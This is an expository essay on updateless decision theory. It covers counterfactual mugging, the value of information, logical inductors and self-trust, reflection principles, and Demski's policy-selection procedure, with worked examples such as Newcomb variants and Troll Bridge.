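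The earlier self's wish for deference depends on which facts the predictor changes when it considers what the agent would have done. *Doubts about Updatelessness* gives an example with an auxiliary bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the deciding bit 75 per cent of the time. If the deciding bit is 0, Omega asks for $1. If it is 1, Omega gives $2 to an agent that would have paid on a 0. An agent that always pays expects 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 50 cents. Now suppose the agent can look at the auxiliary bit first, and Omega keeps that bit fixed when it considers what the agent would have done. If the auxiliary bit is 1, a policy of paying is worth 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 1 = $1.25. If it is 0, the same policy is worth 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −25 cents, so a policy of refusing, which is worth nothing, is better. Looking first and then choosing a policy is worth 62.5 cents on average, so the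 earlier self wants the later self to update fully on the auxiliary bit while still ignoring the deciding bit. If Omega also changes the auxiliary bit in its counterfactual, the advantage can disappear, and the agent should then fix its policy before it looks at either bit.

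## Why an earlier self usually wants its later self to think

In most decisions, unlike Omega's game, an agent does better to calculate first. Suppose someone offers the agent a $10 bet, at even odds, on the parity of a distant digit of pi. The agent may bet on even, bet on odd or decline. If it chooses before calculating, each bet is equally likely to win or lose $10, so all three options have an expected value of $0. If it calculates first, it picks the right side and wins $10 whatever the digit is. The earlier self can foresee this without knowing which side its later self will take, so it would pay almost $10 to keep the choice open rather than bind its later self to either bet.

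### The value of free information

I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967, a decade before he wrote about dynamic probability. He showed that free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) calls this theorem a cornerstone of decision theory.

The proof takes a few lines. Let V(a, o) be the expected payoff of action a once the agent has seen result o. Whatever o turns out to be, the best action at that point is worth at least as much as any action fixed in advance. This remains true after averaging over the possible results, and it holds for every fixed action, including the one that looks best now. So

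E[maxₐ V(a, o)] ≥ maxₐ E[V(a, o)]

The left side is the value of waiting for the result, and the right side is the value of choosing now. In the parity bet, the inequality is 10 ≥ 0. The two sides are equal if the same action is best whatever the result is.

A graph of the best option's value shows the same thing. If p is the probability of "even", a bet on even is worth 20p − 10 dollars and a bet on odd is worth 10 − 20p, so the best option is worth |20p − 10|. The graph is a V that touches zero at p = 1/2 and rises to $10 at either end. Information moves p left or right, and on a curve of this shape the average height afterward is never below the starting height. Even a rough check that moves p from 1/2 to 0.3 or 0.7, with equal chances, is worth $4. *Increasing Value of Information Implies Separable Utility* (2025) derives its general result from this property of convex curves, known as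 Jensen's inequality.

The theorem holds only if the evidence is free. For example, it doesn't justify spending $12 on computing time to decide a $10 bet. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* also lists some technical requirements on the agent's prior, dynamic consistency (in the weaker, textbook sense), and the independence of states from acts, which means that the agent's action must not change how likely each state of the world is. This independence can fail in games, and extra information can then lower an agent's expected utility.

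Applying the theorem to calculations also requires the agent's present probability to be the average of its possible later ones. Only then does the right side of the inequality, which averages the values the agent expects to assign later, equal an action's value now. Updating on an observation guarantees this. Before the report about the die, a six had probability 1/6, which is the average of 1/3 (after "even") and 0 (after "odd"). There is no such guarantee for a calculation, because ordinary probability theory describes reasoners who would already know the digit. An agent might give "even" a probability of 1/2 today and still expect to give it 0.8 tomorrow.

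### A market in mathematical sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced logical inductors, whose probabilities avoid this mismatch in the long run. A logical inductor is a market in which a share in a mathematical sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 1/2. Prices change from day to day while a slow theorem prover publishes more proved sentences. The prices should become reasonable long before the proofs arrive.

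Each trader's computing time may grow no faster than some polynomial in the number of the day. Garrabrant and colleagues judge a trader by valuing its holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor but have no upper limit.

Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day t, the trader has risked about t/2 dollars by then. After that, it gains 50 cents a day with no further risk. A market is a logical inductor if no trader with limited computing time can exploit it. This requirement is weaker than that of the old betting argument for logical omniscience. Someone who happens to know a digit can still win a bet against a logical inductor, but no efficient strategy can make unlimited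 profits while risking only a bounded amount.

Garrabrant and colleagues also show how to build one. Each day their algorithm combines a growing list of traders, each limited to a budget, into one trader. It then searches for prices at which this trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences turn out to be true, so the trader's total gain stays below $1. Such prices always exist because the traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices. For example, a trader that buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 must place no order at some price in between.

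A logical inductor's prices eventually reflect any pattern in mathematics that a trader could profit from. Where there is no usable pattern, they settle at the observed frequency. A program can compute the nth digit of pi quickly enough that the inductor learns it by about day n. To illustrate the second case, Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use digits at positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that the digits soon lie far beyond any feasible calculation. If no efficient method can predict them, the inductor comes to give a probability of about 10 per cent to each claim that such a digit is a 7. Likewise, an inductor in the position of the earlier self in the parity bet gives "even" a probability of about 1/2 until it has had time to do the calculation.

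### Trusting later beliefs

Write Pₙ for the inductor's probabilities on day n, Eₙ for its expectations on that day, and Pₘ for its probabilities on some later day m. For any list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a program can write out efficiently, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[Pₘ(φₙ)]

A logical inductor's current probability for a statement is roughly its current expectation of its later probability. If the current probability were 0.5 and the expected later probability were 0.8, a trader could buy shares in the statement now and sell them later at an expected profit.

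Agreement on average is not enough to justify leaving a decision to a later self. Imagine one that always gets the parity backwards. Half the time it will be certain of "even" and half the time certain of "odd", which averages to 1/2, so it passes the test. But an agent that left the bet to it would lose $10 every time. A further theorem, which Garrabrant and colleagues call Self-Trust, rules this out. Very roughly,

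E_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p

The inductor gives φ a probability of at least about 95 per cent conditional on later giving it a probability above 95 per cent, even if it now thinks φ is unlikely.

Paradoxical sentences are an exception. Let φ be true exactly when the inductor's later probability for φ is below 1/2. If that later probability is exactly 1/2, φ is false, and the inductor can work this out in advance. So if it supposes that the later probability will be exactly 1/2, it gives φ a probability near 0 and disagrees with its later self. If it supposes only that the later probability will be extremely close to 1/2, it gives φ a probability of about 1/2. The precise theorem uses a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one, so that it covers the second kind of supposition but not the first.

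The approximation signs mean that the error shrinks to zero as the days go by, but the theorems set no limit on how long this takes. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23 and the market would still count as a logical inductor, because the definition allows any finite number of bad days. Nor can anyone calculate a safe waiting time. A program that could compute, for each provable sentence, when its price would come within any given distance of $1 and stay there could be used to decide which sentences are provable, and no program can do that. An agent early in its reasoning therefore can't use these theorems to prove that its later self deserves trust. Garrabrant and colleagues also acknowledge that their algorithm is far too slow to use and has no way of deciding what to think about.

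### The argument for thinking longer

With some extra assumptions, these results imply that a logical inductor choosing from a small set of actions comes to prefer thinking longer before it acts. The later self's highest estimate is at least as high as its estimate of any particular action A. The earlier self expects its later estimates to match its present ones on average, so it expects that highest estimate to be at least its present estimate of A. It therefore considers waiting at least as good as A, for every A. An agent that waits can also respond to things its earlier self never thought of, unlike one that follows a fixed plan.

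The difficulty is that choosing A today and choosing A after more thought are different events, and they may have different consequences. With that distinction made explicit, the argument becomes a chain:

value of choosing A now
≤ expected later estimate of A, if the agent waits
≤ expected highest later estimate, if the agent waits
= value of waiting

The second inequality is arithmetic. The final equality requires the later self's estimates to be trustworthy when it acts on them, and the backwards calculator shows what happens if they aren't. But the argument depends mainly on the first inequality, which assumes that an action chosen now is worth no more than the earlier self expects the later self to judge it worth. Trust in later beliefs doesn't guarantee this, because such trust concerns two estimates of the same quantity, and the estimates here may be of different quantities.

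The assumption can fail when an onlooker responds to early commitments but not to what the later self would do. In a variant of the example of the trader whose bank account could have a lock, the researcher with the virus can't read the trader's code. He can see whether there is a lock, and he assumes that anyone without one will pay. If the trader locks the account today, the researcher leaves it alone and the trader loses nothing. If the trader waits, the virus arrives, and by then refusing means losing at least $150 million, so the later self pays $100 million. Refusing was worth $0 when chosen early, but the later self judges it to be worth −$150 million or less. More thought doesn't help the later self, because the researcher has already acted.

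The other way is for the later self to make errors that the earlier self can predict. Suppose the agent can win $10 if a distant digit is not a 7 and lose $10 if it is. Taking the bet now is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = $8. With a sound program, calculating first would be worth $9, because the agent would decline whenever the digit was a 7. But the earlier self knows that half the time, at random, the program prints "7" whatever the digit is, and that the later self will believe it. On average the later self will judge the bet to be worth −$1. Waiting is then worth only $4.50, so the earlier self should take the bet now.

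The earlier self could also leave a note about the fault, and a later self that understood the note would correct for the error. Predictable errors therefore justify binding the later self only when it can't use the warning. In a logical inductor, a lasting error of this kind would let some trader make money, which is why the theorems can rule it out in the long run.

### Testing the assumption on a mathematical coin

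The assumption holds for one of the two versions of Omega in the dispute between Nesov and his commenter, and fails for the other. As before, Omega asks for $10 if the digit is even and may give $100 if it is odd.

| Action and setting | Value of choosing it now | Expected later estimate of it, if the agent waits | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on "even" at even odds | $0 | $0 | $10 |
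| Pay, if Omega runs the agent's program unaltered | $45 | $45 | $50 |
| Pay, if Omega replaces the result with "even" | $45 | −$5 | $0 |

In the second row, a later self that finds "even" will judge that paying is worth −$10, and one that finds "odd" will judge that it is worth $100. These average to $45, so the assumption holds, and the earlier self does better by letting its later self calculate and act on the result.

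In the third row, a later self that finds "odd" gains nothing by deciding to pay, because the altered program refuses. The possible estimates are −$10 and $0. Their average is $50 below the value of committing now, and that $50 is the earlier self's expected reward on "odd".

This failure differs somewhat from both earlier examples. Omega doesn't respond only to early commitments, since it would also reward an agent that paid without having bound itself. And the later self is right about the digit and about what paying will cost, but it gives no weight to a case it has ruled out, while its earlier self gave that case half the weight. A logical inductor could trust its later beliefs about pi completely and still want to bind its later self here. The self-trust theorems therefore support thinking longer about ordinary bets, but they can't settle what to do about Omega. To handle this, at least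 one proposed decision procedure leaves most questions to the later self and follows an earlier self only where the later self's estimate would predictably leave something out.

### Reflection and its exceptions

Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle much like self-trust, which he called reflection. In its simplest form, it requires you to give a claim probability r now, on the supposition that you will give it probability r later. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* discusses a more general version, in which your present probability must lie within the range of probabilities you might have at some later time. For example, if you are sure your probability will be between 0.6 and 0.8 tomorrow, it shouldn't be 0.5 today.

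The principle has well-known exceptions. A man may expect that at midnight he will be drunk and certain he can drive home safely, but this gives him no reason to be certain of it now. Someone also shouldn't doubt what she is eating for dinner because she will have forgotten it in a year. The drunk man's later self will make a predictable error, as the agent with the faulty program did, while the diner's later self will know less than she does now.

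Reflection can also fail for a person who is sober and careful. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Before the experiment, she gives heads a probability of 1/2. Many philosophers think she should give it 1/3 whenever she wakes, because only one of the three possible awakenings follows heads. If they are right, she knows on Sunday that she will later give heads a probability of 1/3, but the correct probability on Sunday is still 1/2.

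*Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* traces Sleeping Beauty's problem to her losing track of time. The general reflection principle holds for agents that update on their evidence, always know the time and forget nothing, but it can fail for agents that don't know the time. Brian Hedden, who thinks rationality depends only on one's present state of mind, rejects reflection altogether.

### When the earlier self knew more

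Under Reflection, the earlier self should defer to the later one because the later one normally has more information. When an agent forgets, the earlier self can have more. Suppose that on Monday an agent proves that a distant digit of pi is even, and allows a 1 per cent chance that it made a mistake. By Friday it has lost the proof and every record of having found one, and nothing in its remaining evidence favours either parity. Should its credence that the digit is even return to 1/2?

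Schwarz (2025), in *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, argues that you should keep a belief that was once supported by better evidence, even after you lose that evidence. He begins with someone who learns from a biologist that frogs have three livers and later forgets the source. Keeping the belief seems reasonable, but Schwarz doesn't rely on this example, because if you usually form such beliefs on good grounds, having this one is itself evidence for it.

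In Schwarz's main example, you start building an exact duplicate of your brain in a vat on Monday, and on Friday you switch it on. The duplicate has the same experiences as you and seems to remember the same life. On a common view of evidence, your evidence on Friday doesn't favour your being the original. If belief should always match present evidence, you should then become about 50 per cent confident that you are the brain in the vat. Schwarz thinks you should stay as confident as you were on Monday that you are an ordinary person. You could have known on Monday everything you would learn by Friday, and none of it seemed then to bear on whether you were one.

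He adds that changing your mind would predictably take you further from the truth and cost you money. On Monday you pay 90 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if you once went to school. By Saturday you are no longer sure that you had a childhood, so you sell the ticket back for 60 cents, a certain loss of 30 cents. Changing your mind in this way would also let people give themselves comforting beliefs. Someone frightened by a lump in his neck could arrange for a hundred copies of himself to be made, each with a harmless cyst, and then become confident that he was one of the copies.

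The argument about money also applies to the forgotten proof. An agent might pay 90 cents for a ticket on "even" on Monday, then sell it for 60 cents on Friday because its probability has drifted back to 1/2. It loses 30 cents although it has learned nothing against "even". It could have avoided the loss by keeping its probability the same.

An obvious objection is that the Friday self can't consult a proof it no longer has, so it is hard to see why the old belief should count. Schwarz answers that the rule governs how a belief state should change over time and doesn't require a later self to look up an old belief and decide whether to adopt it. In a shorter piece, *Dynamic rationality*, he admits that most philosophers don't seem to accept rules of this kind, but he finds their position implausible. If rationality only required matching beliefs to present sensory input, he points out, people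 would have to give up most of their beliefs about the room whenever they closed their eyes. Defenders of the evidence-only view must therefore have a broader idea of evidence, which he complains they rarely explain.

Another of Schwarz's cases shows a limit of the rule. A treasure is in one of three chests. Someone opens the red chest in front of you on Monday and the green one on Tuesday. If you see the treasure, he resets your mind overnight to the state it would have been in had the chest been empty. Your beliefs on Wednesday then can't depend on what you saw. Schwarz favors giving each chest a probability of one third throughout, as if you had learned nothing. By the same reasoning, an agent can carry Monday's conclusion forward after losing the proof only if its memory won't be reset in a way that removes the conclusion too.

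Reflection and Schwarz's argument both concern what to believe, and in both the agent defers to its better-informed self. An agent that pays Omega defers about what to do, and it defers to the self that knew less. A single agent can face both questions at once. Suppose it knew nothing about the digit on Sunday, proved on Monday that the digit was even, and had forgotten the proof by Friday, when Omega asks for $10. If Schwarz is right, it should still be 99 per cent sure that the digit is even. At that probability the policy of paying is worth 100 − 110 × 0.99 = −$8.90, so an agent that acts on its belief refuses. An agent that defers to its Sunday self pays, because the policy was worth $45 on Sunday, even though it is still 99 per cent sure that the digit is even.

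## Choosing a policy early and calculating later

To defer to its Sunday self, an agent must be able to work out what that self would have recommended. A logical inductor makes this possible because it produces a dated series of belief states, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, and the agent can recompute any of them later. The agent must also pick a date, since its Saturday and Sunday selves may have disagreed. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (abramdemski, 2017) builds a decision procedure on this idea. (The username belongs to Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Understanding Trust*.) Demski's agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy. It then runs the inductor for much longer, and the policy determines how it turns the better beliefs into an action.

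The earlier self in this procedure sees theorems as usual, unlike the universal inductor, which starts without any. It doesn't know a distant digit because it hasn't had time to calculate it.

### The selection rule

The agent faces a series of separate decision problems and has more computing time for the later ones. On problem n, it can run the inductor as far as Pₙ, but it chooses its policy with a much earlier state Pₘ, where m = f(n). The function f sets the early budget, and Demski gives log(n) as an example. In slightly simplified notation, the procedure is

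best(n) = the policy p in Πₙ that maximises Eₘ(U(x) | f(x) = m and policy(x) = p)

policy(n) = a random member of Πₙ if the agent is exploring, otherwise best(n)

A(n) = the action that policy(n) returns on reading Pₙ

Πₙ is the set of candidate policies, each a program that reads the late belief state Pₙ and returns an action. One policy is "pay, whatever Pₙ implies about the digit". Another is "take the action with the highest expected utility under Pₙ", which leaves the decision to an updateful later self. The earlier self therefore chooses how much of the decision to leave to the later one.

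Eₘ is the expected value under the early beliefs, and U(x) is the payoff in problem x. The rule refers to x rather than n because n may be so large that the early market doesn't yet trade sentences about it. The early market instead estimates how well a policy does in an unspecified problem with an early budget of m. Leaving the problem unspecified should do little harm, because the policy can look up sentences about the true n in Pₙ.

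Exploring means occasionally choosing a policy at random, at moments that the early market can't predict. Without exploration, an agent could keep a false belief about an option it never tries. For example, an agent offered either $5 or $10 might start out believing that taking the $10 would leave it $10 poorer. It would then take the $5 every time and never learn that its belief was false.

The set Πₙ has to grow with n so that it eventually includes the best policy. If it grows too fast, most of its policies are new and poorly estimated, and the one with the highest estimate will tend to be overrated. Suppose the highest estimate is $2 too high on average. A trader could find all the policies with estimates within $1 of the highest, bet that they are overrated, and make money until the bias disappeared. The set can therefore grow only as fast as the early market's traders can find these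 policies and bet against them. Demski doesn't work out the rate but thinks a suitable one probably exists.

The rule uses only the early market's expectations of what will happen if the agent adopts a given policy, without referring to a world where mathematics is different. Demski counts this as an advantage. Someone outside a decision problem can put different agents into it and compare how they do, but an agent inside the problem faces only the situation as it is. Going back to a state of ignorance recovers something like the outside view. It also gives a different version of the problem at each level of computing power, and Demski accepts that none of them stands out as the correct one.

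### A digit that costs a million steps

Suppose the full budget is a billion computing steps and f is the cube root, so the early budget is 1,000 steps. (Measuring the date of a belief state in steps is a simplification.) Omega plays Nesov's version of the game, in which it predicts by replacing the result of the agent's calculation with "even". The game uses a digit of pi and the usual $10 and $100. The digit is in fact even.

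| Cost of calculating the digit | Early probability of "even" | Early value of paying | When Omega asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 steps | 0.5 | $45 | The agent pays |
| 1,000,000 steps, but a quick test strongly suggests "even" | 0.95 | −$4.50 | The agent refuses |
| 100 steps | about 1 | about −$10 | The agent refuses |

In the top row, the agent has finished the calculation by the time it acts and is nearly certain that the digit is even. It still pays, because its policy doesn't depend on the digit. In the bottom row, the earlier self already knew that Omega would ask, so it had no reason to commit to paying. Whether the agent pays therefore depends on how hard the digit is to calculate, although Omega's offer is the same throughout.

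The same earlier self leaves ordinary bets on the million-step digit to its later self by choosing the policy "bet on whichever side Pₙ favours". It would also let its later self act on the calculation if Omega ran the agent's program unaltered.

Stuart Armstrong asked under the post whether the agent could look for muggings at the start and decide then what to do, or commit to ignoring the coin. Demski replied that an inductor's initial beliefs are too poor to recognise a mugging. Ignoring the coin would work in this case, but he doubted that all information divides neatly into kinds to use and kinds to ignore. Choosing a policy lets the earlier self decide how to respond to each piece of information.

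The top row also assumes that the earlier self can tell that the digit is hard to calculate. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness*, a shorter 2018 post by Demski, showed why this matters with an agent that searches for proofs. The agent looks for short proofs, Omega looks for medium-length ones, and proving which way the coin lands takes a long one. Omega gives the reward if it can prove "if the coin lands on the asking side, the agent pays".

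This agent pays, but partly by accident. It can't rule out a medium-length proof that the coin landed on the other side. With such a proof, Omega could prove anything about what the agent does on the asking side, so it would reward every agent, including those that refuse. The agent therefore never works out what refusing would earn, and it pays because paying is the only option it can evaluate. The commenter concluded that an agent too weak to determine how the coin landed can't prove that this is hard to determine either.

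Demski answered that a logical inductor can judge without a proof that some kinds of facts are hard to calculate, using experience or assumptions from cryptography. If it can't judge this, it is right to give some probability to the predictor working out the coin's outcome. The commenter conceded that this might be true, in which case it would be enough to spend a small, fixed amount of time choosing a program that looks good, then run it.

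### A predictor with less computing power than the agent

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor places $1,000 in a transparent box and either $1 million or nothing in an opaque one. It puts in the million only if it expects the agent to take the opaque box alone. The agent then takes either the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

In the variant called Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor, so it can simulate the predictor and learn what is in the opaque box before choosing. Whatever it finds, taking both boxes gives it $1,000 more, so it takes both. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can follow this short argument, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent ends up with $1,000, while a weaker agent might have won $1 million. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* presents this as a type of problem in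 which more computing power seems to hurt the agent.

That post also works through Vladimir Slepnev's exact version. The predictor searches for proofs up to a fixed length in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. The agent uses the weaker axioms of ordinary arithmetic but can search without limit. The agent looks first for a proof that some action yields $1,001,000, then $1 million, then $1,000, and takes the first action it finds a proof for. If the box is full, the agent can reproduce the predictor's whole search, so it proves that two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and takes both boxes. If the box is empty, it finds no proof of a larger payoff, proves that two-boxing yields $1,000, and again takes both. The predictor can prove all this quickly, so it leaves the box empty.

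The result reverses if the agent has the stronger axioms but limited time, and the predictor has the weaker axioms and unlimited time. The agent can then prove that it one-boxes if and only if the predictor proves that it does, and it wins the million. One commenter noted that in the losing version the agent can't prove from its axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so two-boxing is arguably correct there.

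The agent can avoid the loss by choosing its policy early. Suppose it still has budgets of 1,000 and a billion steps, and the predictor runs for 100,000 steps and fills the box if it gives one-boxing a probability of at least 95 per cent. After 1,000 steps, the agent can't tell from its market whether the box is full. But if it has learned that the predictor nearly always foresees its policy, it will value one-boxing at about $1 million and two-boxing at about $1,000, so it chooses one-boxing. The predictor has time to repeat this 1,000-step calculation, so it predicts one-boxing and fills the box. By the end of the billion steps, the agent knows that the $1 million is there, but it still follows its policy and leaves the $1,000.

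An agent can exploit the cutoff slightly with a policy of one-boxing with a probability just above 95 per cent. It still finds the million, and it collects the extra $1,000 almost one time in 20, which is worth about $50 on average. If the predictor instead fills the box in proportion to its confidence, each percentage point of two-boxing costs $10,000 and brings in $10, so the agent does best by always one-boxing.

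With an early budget of a million steps, the agent would do much worse, because the early market could simulate the predictor before choosing a policy. It would then have the same reason to two-box as the agent that simulates first and decides afterwards. Choosing early helps only if the predictor has time to reproduce the choice.

The timing also affects what the agent learns from exploring. *Predictable Exploration*, a forerunner of the procedure, notes that random exploration normally shows an agent only what happens when it acts unpredictably. An agent that one-boxes only at moments the predictor can't foresee finds an empty box each time and concludes that one-boxing is worthless. If the agent instead uses a 1,000-step calculation to choose when to explore, a 100,000-step predictor can foresee the exploration and fill the box, so the agent learns what predictable one-boxing earns.

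Stopping a proof search early wouldn't work as well as stopping a logical inductor early. A comment under the same post describes a predictor that uses stronger axioms than the agent. The agent would have to stop early enough for the predictor to prove what the agent will do, but late enough to have checked that the predictor makes no false predictions. It seems very unlikely that any one moment meets both conditions. A logical inductor probably does have a suitable moment, because it can learn to trust a stronger reasoner from that reasoner's track record.

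Demski extends the idea to an agent whose creator will run it only if it will predictably plant flowers. The agent would rather not plant them, but it prefers planting to never existing. If the early market doesn't yet know whether the agent exists, it chooses to plant, for the same reason that it chooses to one-box. But a designer might well give the agent axioms about itself, or sensory data, from which the early market could infer that the agent exists, and the market would then no longer have that reason to plant.

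The procedure does not pay people just because they can predict it. In a problem called XOR blackmail, an accurate predictor sends a letter asking for money if either a rare disaster has happened or the agent will pay on receiving the letter, but not both. An agent that would pay therefore gets the letter whenever there is no disaster, while an agent that would refuse gets it only when there is one. Disasters are equally common either way, so the policy chosen using the early market is to refuse.

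### Gains that the later self shares

*Two Types of Updatelessness* distinguishes two kinds of problem in which an agent may decide as its earlier self would have wanted. In what Demski calls "all-upside" problems, such as Agent Simulates Predictor, the self that makes this choice benefits from it. Likewise, the agent that leaves $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem gets $1 million. In "mixed-upside" problems, such as counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays Omega $10 gets nothing in return, and the gain goes to other possible selves, which the paying self no longer believes in.

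Only mixed-upside cases depend on how probable the earlier self considered each outcome. In counterfactual mugging, paying is worth 100 − 110p dollars, so whether to pay depends entirely on the earlier self's p. In Newcomb's problem, which is all-upside, one-boxers get $1 million and two-boxers get $1,000 if the predictor foresees their policy, so there are no odds to weigh. The symmetric game is also all-upside, because paying gains $9,900 on either parity. The earlier self must still know that the predictor will foresee its policy, but it doesn't need a view about the odds on the coin.

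A commenter objected that the gain goes to a different possible self in both kinds of problem. An agent facing a full box could prevent that situation from ever arising by deciding to two-box, whereas an agent facing Omega's request exists whatever it decides. Demski largely agreed and restated the distinction in terms of commitments. An all-upside commitment rules out some possible worlds and is certain to be an improvement, whereas a mixed-upside commitment is a gamble. He thought the distinction mattered especially for mathematics, where it is unclear which prior is the real one.

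Policy selection handles both all-upside cases and gambles, at least when f is suitable. Demski suggested that an agent might do better with two mechanisms, one that gives firm guarantees in all-upside cases and a rougher one for gambles. Another commenter thought that studying anything less than full updatelessness was a waste of time. The commenter argued that an agent that can modify itself today and expects counterfactual mugging tomorrow will modify itself to pay, so no design that refuses to pay will last. Demski replied that stability under self-modification may be incompatible with logical uncertainty, in which case researchers would have to give up one of them or find another way to get its benefits.

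### Troll Bridge

In the Troll Bridge problem, Demski's procedure fails no matter how small its early budget is. An agent gets $10 for crossing a bridge safely and $5 for staying put. A troll blows up the bridge, leaving the agent with nothing, if the agent crosses because it is exploring, but not if it crosses on purpose.

An agent that starts out afraid of the bridge will cross only when exploring, see the bridge explode and conclude that it was right. An agent that starts out confident also ends up staying. Suppose the early market has a proof that crossing yields nothing. The best policy is then to stay, so if the agent crosses, it must be exploring, the bridge explodes and crossing yields nothing. The agent can therefore prove that if the claim "crossing yields nothing" has a proof, the claim is true. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this about a claim can also prove the claim.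 The agent therefore proves that crossing yields nothing, and it stays.

A slower-growing f only postpones this. The early budget must keep growing for the early beliefs to improve, so it will eventually be large enough for the proof. Demski said he hadn't checked the argument in detail. Paul Christiano doubted it and suggested looking at a market in which a trader who badly wants to cross starts with 90 per cent of the money. Demski expected that trader to go broke once the theorem prover began to prove that crossing is bad, but agreed that someone should check.

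### How early is early enough?

Even in the problems that the procedure can solve, it works only if f lets the early market run long enough for its prices to reflect the situation, but not so long that they already reflect the fact that the policy is supposed to gamble on. A logical inductor's prices may be bad on any finite number of days, and a policy chosen on one of those days may be worthless. *Predictable Exploration* proposes choosing the policy at the earliest stage where the agent can choose sensibly, but it warns of "the madness of the early stages" and says that it isn't clear what "sensible" should mean.

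With a billion steps in all, replacing the cube root with a base-2 logarithm cuts the early budget from 1,000 steps to about 30. The agent might then pay even on the 100-step digit, but only if 30 steps were enough to learn what Omega does. If the market still assigned equal probability to Omega and No-mega, who rewards refusers, the agent would refuse. Demski regards this as a real trade-off, because an agent willing to gamble on easier mathematical coins has to take crazier possibilities seriously. He calls his procedure a "dirty trick" that gives no insight into the right choice of f.

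The discussion of *Two Types of Updatelessness* illustrates the difficulty with a mugging that depends on whether a large, random-looking number is prime. Many quick tests give evidence about whether such a number is prime without settling the question. Suppose Omega picks a random number of about 100 digits. If the number isn't prime, Omega asks for $10. If it is prime, Omega gives $1,000 to agents who would have paid.

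| What the earlier self has had time to learn | Probability of "prime" | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|
| How common primes of this size are | about 1/230 | −$5.61 |
| Also that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide the number | about 1/61 | $6.45 |
| That some larger number divides it | 0 | −$10 |

As the early budget grows, the best policy changes from refusing to paying, then back to refusing. The earlier self's probability at each stage is reasonable given what it has learned by then, and nothing identifies one stage as the right time to choose.

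One commenter tried to avoid the choice by considering Omega's ignorance rather than the agent's. The agent would model how Omega came to pick this mathematical fact and decide on that basis. Demski objected that an agent has no reason to want this. Omega might ask for $10 in the real world in return for $1 million in a world that the agent always considered incredibly unlikely, merely because Omega thought that world likely. The commenter largely gave up the proposal, but still held that the agent shouldn't pay if Omega searches for complicated false statements and offers its reward only if they are true, even if the agent can't tell that they are false.

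Richard Ngo suggested choosing the policy in stages. The agent would run the inductor to f(f(n)) and use those beliefs to decide how to use the beliefs at f(n), which it would then use to decide how to use Pₙ. If n is a billion and f is the cube root, the beliefs after 10 steps would determine how the agent uses those after 1,000. Martín Soto replied that extra stages give more protection against learning too much, but also give more influence to the earliest beliefs, which are the silliest. A designer still has to decide how fast f should grow.

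Soto considered the general problem unsolvable. A market state can be too early to have learned enough, or so late that it has learned too much. To stop at the right point, an agent would already have to know which facts it is better off not using. Unless it happened to start with the right prior, it could find this out only by thinking, and by then it might have learned those facts. Demski's answer to Ngo was to follow human intuitions about which facts to treat as open. He thought an agent may give up control to beings that we don't think exist if it ignores too much of what it learns, and may miss chances to cooperate if it uses too much.

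### Being wrong about mathematics forever

A poor early choice does more damage if the agent can't revise it. The basic procedure chooses a new policy for each problem, but for an agent that makes many connected decisions, Demski considers choosing one policy for the whole sequence. The agent can keep thinking, but only under the policy it started with. A clever policy might lead the agent to work out what better policies would do and copy them, but the early market isn't guaranteed to choose such a policy.

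Wyeth (2025), in *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, objects to updateless decision theory because an updateless agent may never recover from a mistaken prior. An ordinary agent usually can, because evidence changes the beliefs it acts on. An updateless agent also learns, but it still judges policies by its prior, so it keeps every commitment its earlier self would have made. If the prior covers mathematics as well, the agent may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about a mathematical question. Wyeth adds that he wouldn't build a robot that way or act that way himself.

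The prime-number game can illustrate the danger. Suppose the earlier self doesn't know how rare large primes are and gives every 100-digit number a probability of 1/2 of being prime. Each week, Omega picks a new number, asks for $10 if it isn't prime and gives $11 to payers if it is. The earlier self expects paying to gain 50 cents a week on average, so it commits to paying permanently. Only about one such number in 230 is prime, so the policy loses about $9.91 a week on average, and the later self may keep paying even if it knows this.

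Deferring to an earlier self can eventually look foolish, even if that self's probabilities were reasonable. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a case in which Omega returns every week to ask for $100 because of the same binary digit of pi. After a hundred weeks, the agent has paid $10,000 for the sake of a world in which that digit is different. Under the usual assumptions, a standard updateless agent keeps paying forever.

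In Demski's basic procedure, the agent's mistakes needn't last that long. The early budget grows from problem to problem, so an error at 1,000 steps no longer matters on a problem where the early market has run long enough to correct it. The objection applies in full to an agent that has a fixed prior or has chosen a single policy for its whole life.

Such an agent can also protect itself if it is unsure of its own estimates. In the weekly game, the earlier self could choose the policy "pay if Pₙ implies that enough numbers of this size are prime, and ignore what it implies about this particular number". If Omega's prediction changes only whether the number is prime, an agent with this policy takes the gamble exactly when it is a good one. But the earlier self chooses this policy only if it suspects that its estimate of 1/2 may be wrong, because otherwise it expects no benefit from consulting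 Pₙ.

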